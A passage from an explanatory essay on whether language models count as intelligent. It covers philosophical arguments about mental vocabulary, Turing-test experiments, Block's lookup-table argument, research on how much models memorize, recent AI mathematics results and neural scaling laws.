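We can describe functional likeness with the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire", which the philosopher David Chalmers uses in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as believing something, whether or not it has a real belief. Suppose an AI agent running errands tells people that a shop closes at five, schedules the shop first in the afternoon, and reorders its errands when someone mentions that the shop now stays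 open until seven. The agent has a quasi-belief about the closing time. If it gave a different time whenever someone reworded the question, no such interpretation would fit.

The prefix "quasi-" works less well for intelligence than for belief. People can say what a quasi-belief might lack, such as consciousness or a grasp of what the words mean. But Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires only success at goals, so a system that meets it lacks nothing that the prefix could refer to. A writer who means functional likeness therefore needs a definition that requires the right kind of inner workings.

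### The case for leaving the marks off

Cappelen and Dever would remove the quotation marks from almost every mental word. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with real beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then add "holistic network assumptions" that connect mental capacities to one another: answering a question involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending. From these connections, they infer a whole mind from one ordinary exchange. They say that the argument doesn't depend on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system.

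They also consider whether people who say "ChatGPT understands questions" are speaking loosely, like someone who says "it's three o'clock" at two minutes to three. One of their tests is retraction, since people usually take back a loose remark when precision matters. For the word "intelligent", this test may count against them. Most of the researchers in Højer and colleagues' survey work in or near a field called artificial intelligence, yet most did not agree, when asked, that the systems were intelligent.

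The bigger difficulty is that the starting point, "It understands the question", already attributes a mental capacity to the system. Someone who would put "understands" in quotation marks has not accepted it as an observation. Cappelen and Dever accuse their opponents of begging the question, but their opponents can accuse them of the same thing. The connections are also open to doubt, because they hold in people but a system might be able to answer questions without wanting anything.

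Cappelen and Dever remove the quotation marks because they think the words inside them are literally true of the system. A reader can accept the argument without thinking that ChatGPT is like a person. Cappelen and Dever call language models "philosophical aliens" and allow for minds whose thoughts and other mental states are very different from ours.

### How the marks get lost

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that language models did better on some problems if they first wrote out intermediate steps, which the researchers called a "chain of thought". In the text they put "reasoning" in quotation marks and left open whether the network was really reasoning, but the paper's title, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, has no quotation marks. LaCroix and colleagues note that technical reports on GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later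 credited the method with improving "reasoning capabilities", and that the developers of Qwen3, another Chinese model, gave it a setting that users switch on to "enable thinking".

Nobody had answered Wei and colleagues' question in the meantime. The models had improved on standard benchmarks, which justifies calling them "intelligent" in a technical sense, but each new report made it easier to take the word in its everyday sense.

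LaCroix and colleagues see this as an example of strategic polysemy. A word is polysemous if it has several related senses, which is usually harmless. It becomes strategic when a speaker uses the word to convey different senses to different audiences, or to convey one sense while remaining able to deny it. LaCroix and colleagues coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a version they think is widespread in AI. A company or researcher uses a familiar word such as "agent" or "hallucination", benefits from what it suggests to the public, and falls back on a narrow definition if anyone objects. If a company calls its system intelligent, an investor may imagine something like a mind, but the company can tell critics that the word refers only to benchmark scores.

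LaCroix and colleagues call this strategic even when nobody intends it, because its effects are foreseeable and journals, investors and newspapers all reward the more exciting word. For the same reason, they don't think scare quotes excuse anyone. They compare the quotes to the ethics statements that many conferences now require, which they say signal responsibility without changing anything substantive.

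Their evidence consists of examples, and they don't test how readers interpret a word with or without quotation marks. Wei and colleagues' paper is a good example of one whose title omits a caveat. It doesn't show that quotation marks are useless when people keep them, as Højer and colleagues did in a title.

LaCroix and colleagues would rather replace the words altogether, and provide a table of translations. An "agent" becomes a model in a control loop with memory, tools and a way of selecting tasks, which is clear and neutral. Some other translations aren't neutral. Under "introspection", they assert that a model has no access to its own internal states and only produces text that resembles a description of them. Researchers would have to run experiments to find that out, so a writer who adopts the translation takes a side on the evidence while seeming only to describe it.

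The worry is much older than language models. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his term for giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND can easily come to believe that it understands. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

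A scaled system usually has no such procedure, because nobody wrote one. The wishful names are now attached to the tests and to the system as a whole. Højer and colleagues point to a long tradition of benchmarks for "understanding" and "reasoning", and a model that scores well on one seems to have the ability in the benchmark's name. One can still apply McDermott's advice by calling the benchmark T17, describing what its questions require, and asking whether a high score would persuade anyone that the model reasons.

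### When only machines get the marks

Some writers put mental words in quotation marks for machines but never for people. Rapaport does this while arguing that the two should be treated alike. He compares the claim that human cognition is nothing but neurons firing with the claim that a language model's "cognition" is nothing but statistical prediction, and he puts quotation marks around only the second "cognition". He argues that we normally judge both by their output, because we can't observe a friend's neurons or follow a model's arithmetic.

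Rapaport raises the same issue about explanations. A model's explanation of its answer may have little to do with how it reached the answer, and a writer might put "explained" in quotation marks for that reason. But some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected also invent reasons for what they have just done, and he wonders whether everyone does this to some extent. If so, the writer should use the marks for people as well, or show that models do it more.

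Rapaport borrows the word "anthropectomy" from the study of animals, where it means the possibly mistaken failure to attribute a human property to an animal. Anthropomorphism is the possibly mistaken attribution of such a property. People who warn about the language used to describe AI usually have only anthropomorphism in mind. Putting quotation marks around every mental word protects a writer from anthropomorphism but makes anthropectomy more likely.

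Treating machines and people differently isn't always a double standard. Tim Maudlin points out that language models came about very differently from people, which may be a good reason to ask for more evidence from them. But quotation marks alone don't offer an argument that someone could answer, as Maudlin does.

The marks can also let a writer avoid making a definite claim. A sceptic might write that a system is "intelligent" and let readers assume that this means it isn't. If the system later does something impressive, the sceptic can say that the marks only signalled suspended judgement or other people's use of the word. LaCroix and colleagues accuse enthusiasts of retreating to a narrower meaning under pressure, and sceptics who use the marks this way do the same. A writer can prevent this with a few extra words, such as "the system scores well on the tests that its developers call intelligence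 tests" or "the system seems intelligent, but it can't learn anything new".

### Turing's prediction

In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words" and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Rapaport judged in January 2026 that the use of words has changed. In Turing's day, "machines can think" sounded like a contradiction in terms, and one definition of "machine" in a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary still described machines as unintelligent. Hardly anyone now thinks that a computer can't think simply because it is a machine. People ask language models for answers and advice every day, and treat them much like human experts. Rapaport writes that educated opinion is "at the very least, divided".

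A word's meaning can widen without anyone settling a philosophical question. In a 1936 paper, Turing used "computer" only for people who did calculations. By 1950 he was writing about human computers and digital computers as two kinds of computer. The meanings of "thinking" and "intelligent" may be widening in the same way. Rapaport also considers the possibility that people will stop caring whether a machine is really intelligent, just as they don't care that smartphones aren't really smart.

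He concludes that whether people take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, and he urges them to err on the side of disbelief. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to rely on an answer, since an intelligent system can still be wrong. It helps less with choosing between the five readings, which depends on what the writer believes about the system.

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. More than 25 years after that date, writers who put "intelligent" in quotation marks generally still expect to be contradicted. If they stop using the marks, educated people may have come to agree with Turing, or people may just have got used to the word, as they did with "smart" in "smartphone".

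## Can performance alone show that a system is intelligent?

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could settle. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then tries to identify the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting this right after five minutes. The interrogator learns nothing about how the machine works, so the game suits people who think performance is sufficient evidence of intelligence.

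### The imitation game with language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, started with a simpler game. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and recognised real humans as human only 67% of the time.

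*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) then used Turing's three-party design. Each interrogator talked to a person and an AI system at once on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will choose the system half the time. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with students at their university and again with people they recruited online. They gave some models a persona prompt, which described a kind of person to imitate and how that person writes. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the overall results.

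| System | Persona? | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that three systems have now been judged human at least 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 with a persona was judged human more often than the real people were. Jones and Bergen also repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations.

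The lower rows of the table show why this is weak evidence of intelligence. GPT-4.5's score halved without the persona, although its weights and the problems it could solve were the same. GPT-4o, which could write working computer programs, did no better than ELIZA, which mostly looks for keywords. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA finds "father" and asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father. When it finds no keyword, it may bring up an earlier remark or give a stock reply.

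Bergen thinks the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". GPT-4.5 would have met Turing's own forecast without the persona, since interrogators then identified the person only 64% of the time. Its success shows that it can keep up a conversation with a stranger who is trying to tell whether it is a machine. That takes a lot of competence with language, but not necessarily much skill at solving problems.

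### Block's lookup machine

A more expert interrogator with more time would be harder to fool, but Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no improvement to the Turing test could make passing it sufficient for intelligence. He begins by strengthening the view he wants to refute. Judges can be too gullible, or they can reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, so he removes them from the definition. On the revised definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. The word "capacity" allows for people who could reply sensibly but don't, for example because they are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

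He then describes a machine that has this capacity.

1. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and each sentence comes from a finite stock of words. The number of possible one-hour conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. In principle, a very large team could list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer.
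3. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything that anyone types within the hour.
5. It nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is look things up.
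6. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block would call Martians who behaved like us intelligent even if they processed information very differently. He claims only that at least one kind of process, the one in his machine, rules out intelligence.

Block thinks that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine rather than to them. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

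*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the last step of the argument. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it has no intelligence. But anyone who defends performance as a test of intelligence this way has to say what is wrong with the behaviour, and Block designed the machine so that each of its replies would make sense.

Language models are hard to classify using Block's distinction. They learn from text that people wrote and sometimes repeat it, but nobody chose their replies in advance. Block says that his imaginary machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and he wishes he could say more about what this richness is. His argument therefore shows that this machine isn't intelligent, but doesn't provide a way to test real systems.

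### How large would the table be?

Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and consider only texts of 100 tokens, which is a short paragraph. The number of possible texts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a table could leave most of them out. Perplexity gives a rough estimate of how many remain. At a perplexity of 10, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ plausible texts of this length, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

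At 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits. Block's machine would need a table more than 10⁸⁷ times as large, even at one bit per entry. No trained network can therefore be Block's machine, and any larger network that anyone could build would still be far too small.

Defenders of the Turing test have long replied that such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe. Tim Maudlin, in his comments on Daily Nous, calls this "true but beside the point", because he thinks the example establishes that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, however large it would have to be.

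He is right about the definition of intelligence. If intelligence were just a capacity for sensible replies, even an impossibly large table would have it. But Maudlin also says that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation of everything we know. That includes the system's size. Someone who can only read the replies has to consider the possibility of a table, however far-fetched, but someone who also knows that the system fits on a few hard drives can rule it out. Size therefore matters when we judge whether a given system is intelligent, even if it is not part of the definition.

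Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This argument depends on language models being unintelligent, which Chen's group disputes.

### How much can a model memorise?

A network too small to be a complete table might still rely on a smaller one, by storing texts it has seen and repeating pieces of them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to work out, so a model can only memorize it. Reproducing an ordinary training text doesn't prove that a model memorized it, because a model that gives the right answer to a sum may have calculated it.

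Each of their sequences had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. After training, they calculated how many bits someone would still need to write down the sequence with the model's help. This number is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the whole sequence, so it is the training loss in different units. If it is close to zero, the model has stored nearly all 704 bits.

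As the researchers added sequences, the amount of information a model stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could therefore hold about 5,000 of these sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The figure depends on what a model is trained to store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. Morris and colleagues measured the limit on models with at most about 20 million weights, so applying it to a frontier model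 requires a large extrapolation.

The extrapolation would have to be badly wrong for models to be mostly storing their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text.

The researchers also trained models on real text. With small datasets, the models memorised. Predictions on new text started to improve only once the data exceeded what a model could store. The researchers suggest this may be because a model that can't store every passage separately has to save space by sharing information between passages. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on a small dataset could complete every training passage, but those trained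 on a large enough dataset completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

That last result holds for text from which the researchers had removed duplicates. Training sets for commercial models may contain a famous speech or a popular test question many times, and a model can easily memorise those. The storage limit shows that a model can't have memorised most of what it read, but it doesn't show that the model worked out its answer to any particular question.

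### Memorising and knowing

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this argument into a definition. The intelligence density of a system is

I = log₂ N / C,

where C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other.

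Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Extending the table to 10,000 entries of the same size lowers the density to about 0.0002. Long multiplication works for numbers of any length and needs only the small table and perhaps 100 bits of rules for carrying, 800 bits in all. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so the method's density is about 6.6*n* / 800, which grows without limit as the numbers get longer.

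Choi says that a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and *knows* a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of outputs grows without bound. By this definition, Block's machine memorises. Choi calculates that a version for 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Choi also argues that any finite system that could answer every arithmetic question would have to contain a method, because there are infinitely many such questions. But Block's test lasts only an hour, and someone can type only finitely many questions in that time. For such a test, Choi has to rely on the low density of the table and the impossibility of building it.

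The definition is a good account of the difference between learning a method and storing answers, but it sets a low bar for intelligence. A few lines of code for long multiplication meet Choi's criterion, and so does a chess program. The criterion also doesn't require correct answers. Choi would call a system that keeps producing new but wrong answers "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one". A small program that can respond to a huge range of inputs, as ELIZA could, may still not be intelligent, because producing many replies from little storage is impressive only if the replies are good.

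Choi says that language models meet the criterion, and suggests that an interrogator check this with a problem too large for a model to have memorised, such as multiplying two very long numbers. The interrogator can then see whether each step of the model's working follows from the one before.

The argument from storage also partly supports Block. Choi's measure depends on C, which nobody can determine from a system's answers. In Choi's sense, a circuit that adds numbers up to a fixed length doesn't know addition, while a general procedure for adding does, even where the two give exactly the same answers. Anyone who argues that a model must be doing something better than lookup because it is small is relying on a fact about its internals.

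### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) base their case on behaviour, but not on the imitation game alone. They describe three levels of evidence, as Johnson reports for UC San Diego. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. They set aside slow learning and the lack of a body or independent goals, which later sections discuss.

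They argue that we should judge models as we judge other people, by inferring that intelligence is the best explanation for the range of things both can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus take up that complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They say that AGI used to mean flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks. Developers can train models on benchmark questions, or very similar ones, and the models may then fail when conditions change slightly. In one group of medical tests, models kept answering accurately when key information was missing, which suggests that they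 weren't using it. The paper also cites an estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, although productivity gains depend on how firms use a technology as well as on what it can do.

They also object that a system could earn good scores fairly without being intelligent. Psychologists have trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do this with new photographs too, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly about people. In an experiment by Quattrociocchi and others, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges, but for different reasons. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that models approximate intelligent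 behaviour increasingly well without being intelligent.

Success on harder, newer and more varied tasks should count in the models' favour against the first objection, that benchmarks are narrow and easy to game. More success may not help against the second, that good behaviour can come from the wrong process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition for the first objection, but that definition is based only on performance, so it doesn't support the second. The news experiment does count as behavioural evidence, because the models' misplaced confidence showed up in what they wrote.

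Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as equal black boxes. The concept of intelligence comes from human minds, and we don't yet fully understand how those work. But engineers built the models, and we know that they operate by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle already explains what the models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. On this view, to establish artificial general intelligence, someone would have to find behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for.

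No machine could meet that condition, because some mechanism accounts for everything a machine does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, and nobody would then conclude that people had never been intelligent. The argument also comes close to the redescription fallacy, since the mechanism may be how the system is intelligent. And "it optimises token prediction" explains little, because it applies equally to a model that solves a problem and to one that fails. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors Vannacci is answering, told Johnson that they had built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

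Maudlin's version of the asymmetry is that a system's history affects how much its behaviour shows about its intelligence. This version is easier to defend because it allows other evidence to compensate when behaviour shows less.

### What the mathematics of late 2026 changes

By early 2026, AI systems had solved several problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that the systems had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques, a view they attribute to the mathematician Terence Tao. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

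They had good grounds for this at the time. A commenter on Leiter Reports quoted a paper on new AI solutions whose authors warn against overexcitement and say that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems. Four earlier AI-assisted solutions had turned out to duplicate published work, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered another problem on the list. Another commenter wrote that language models can interpolate between things they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them, and that there was no reason to expect them to produce original proofs.

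The results of the following autumn were of a different kind. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI published in October. They multiply whole numbers, and compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Experts widely believed that nobody could beat this bound for multiplication, according to a note by David Harvey (2026). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in the standard model of linear circuits, where it takes about *n*√(log *n*) operations and no method can do better. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859.

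In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model constructed spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof-checking language Lean has verified the main result.

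These results refute the claim that AI solves only minor or neglected problems. Specialists had worked on these questions for decades, so nobody can say that the right expert could easily have answered them. The results also avoid two weaknesses of ordinary tests, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found, and a proof checker doesn't accept an argument because it sounds convincing. The results are also the best evidence against the idea that models only echo people, at least in Block's sense of "echo". Someone had already thought of any pun the lookup machine makes, but nobody had written down these constructions. In the case of multiplication, a system that only repeated expert opinion would have answered that the bound couldn't be beaten.

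The claim that models only recombine known techniques is harder to refute because it is vague. Every proof uses older definitions and theorems, and specialists may disagree about whether a particular combination amounts to a new method. But if "recombining" covers the solution of a major open problem, it also covers much of the best human mathematics, so it no longer shows that a system lacks intelligence. The claim about interpolation has a similar weakness. Another commenter on Leiter Reports points out that in a space with very many dimensions, almost any new input lies outside the examples a network has seen.

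A sceptic could still imagine a mathematical version of Block's machine, a program that writes out every possible string of tokens and runs each through a proof checker. It would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof the checker can verify, yet it would be no more intelligent than the lookup table. But finding a proof of only 100 tokens could take up to 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. A real system has to rule out nearly all the possibilities without trying them, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability. OpenAI's successes don't show how efficient its systems' search was, because we don't know from them how many attempts the systems made or how many other problems they failed to solve.

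Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check the answers. A proof about four-dimensional spaces is weak evidence about whether the same model will notice that a news story is poorly supported or that a medical record is missing something important. We therefore need evidence from those other kinds of work to judge the objection that models are unreliable outside controlled tests. The mathematical results do weaken the complaint by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models struggle with long chains of reasoning.

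These proofs have no effect on objections that concern only how a system works. In the discussion on Daily Nous, someone asked Maudlin whether he would ever count a system very unlike a human as intelligent on its performance alone, if its results were good enough. He answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." Someone who agrees with him can accept all of these proofs and still want to know what happened inside the network that produced them.

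## Why does generic training produce abilities that nobody designed?

Behaviour that nobody planned is a bug in most software but normal in neural networks, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence.

Part of the reason is that text is full of the results of people's thinking. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a text that begins "2534 + 7261 =". A network that can add will assign a high probability to the right answer. Amodei gave Patel the example of a story in which Mary leaves something in a room and Chuck takes it away without her seeing. Keeping track of what Mary believes helps to predict how the story continues.

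Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so it can build up skills that nobody specified. This explains why the skills would be useful to a network, but not why training finds them or why the loss falls as regularly as it does.

### The law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor training time was in short supply, the loss followed

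L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of weights and N_c is a constant. This is a power law: multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the weights multiplies it by 0.95. Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The researchers could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and move the loss by only a few percent.

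These exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many weights. It argues that the law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can train small, cheap models to forecast the loss of a very expensive one.

Kaplan's group concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and disagreed. They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and proposed a law that includes both:

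L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and finite training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. They estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With this value of E, even an ideal predictor would be about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among six equally likely tokens.

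Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, while Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives these losses:

| Model | Ideal predictor | Finite network | Finite data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
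| Gopher | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, though its loss was lower by less than 0.03. The loss is an average per token, so small differences add up over a long text. Lowering it by ΔL multiplies the probability of a whole text of n tokens by e^(nΔL). Over 1,000 tokens, the gap between these two models makes the true text about a hundred billion times as probable under Chinchilla.

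*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the Chinchilla law assumes a network is trained on each token only once. That assumption is getting harder to satisfy because compute is growing exponentially and the supply of good text is not. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) therefore converts each repeated or paraphrased token into an equivalent amount of fresh text. With this conversion, runs that reuse data fit the Chinchilla curve.

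Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tracked how often a model solved held-out problems as its training went on. An S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives it as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its gains, and B sets how steep the curve is. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Amodei described exactly this pattern for scores in mathematics contests, so his straight line doesn't show that there is no ceiling further on. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit the curve, and forecasts for coding and planning were less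 so. Kaplan and colleagues followed some of their trends for pretraining across seven orders of magnitude.

### Why the loss falls so regularly

Amodei's tentative explanation to Patel was that language has a long tail of patterns. A few, such as the usual order of nouns and verbs, appear constantly. The rarer and subtler the patterns, the more of them there are, and each tenfold increase in scale captures some more of the tail.

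Michaud and colleagues turned this kind of idea into a mathematical model. They suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The *k*th skill helps predict a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(1+a).

Suppose that each skill takes the same amount off the loss wherever it helps. A network that has learned the first *n* skills still lacks all the later ones, so its avoidable loss is proportional to

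Σ k^−(1+a), summed over all k greater than n, ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+a) dk = n^−a / a.

The avoidable loss therefore falls as n^−a. If a = 0.5, a network with a hundred times as many skills has a tenth of the avoidable loss, because 100^0.5 = 10. If every skill uses the same number of weights, *n* grows in proportion to N, which gives a scaling law for size. The exponent for language is much smaller. The researchers measured 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open models, and at that value a hundredfold increase in skills would cut the avoidable loss by only about a third.

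They tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The network usually went quite suddenly from failing a puzzle to solving it, at a different point for each puzzle, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, as the theory predicted.

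The pattern is less clear in real text. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Perhaps most tokens depend on many skills at once, or perhaps learning doesn't come in separate pieces at all. They say that assuming it does was probably their riskiest assumption. They also looked for the skills directly, by taking 10,000 tokens and grouping together those that would change the network's weights in similar ways during training. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is consistent with the theory, but it is too imprecise to rule out many others.

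The theory is less accurate about data. If the exponent for size is a, the exponent for data should be a/(1 + a), which is always smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.348 for size, which implies about 0.26 for data, but they measured 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar error for the number of training steps, where the quanta model usually predicts slower improvement than researchers find. One way to repair the theory is to keep the long tail and drop the idea that skills are all or nothing. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a version in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

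In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) explain scaling without assuming separate skills. They suggest that the features that matter for predicting the next token may lie on a surface, or manifold, whose number of dimensions, *d*, is far smaller than that of the raw data. Similarly, a point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough to locate it on the sheet. A network covers the manifold with small regions and fits a simple function in each.

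1. Making every region half as wide takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many weights.
2. If the function in each region is a straight-line fit, halving the width divides the error by 4 and the squared error by 16.
3. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

With eight dimensions, for example, the exponent would be 0.5. The prediction worked well when small networks learned to imitate other networks, because the researchers could choose the number of dimensions, *d*. In language, an exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions, but the researchers measured at least 90 inside GPT-type models. This result doesn't refute the theory, which says only that the exponent should be at least 4/d, but it means the theory fails to predict the exponent for language, the case people care about most.

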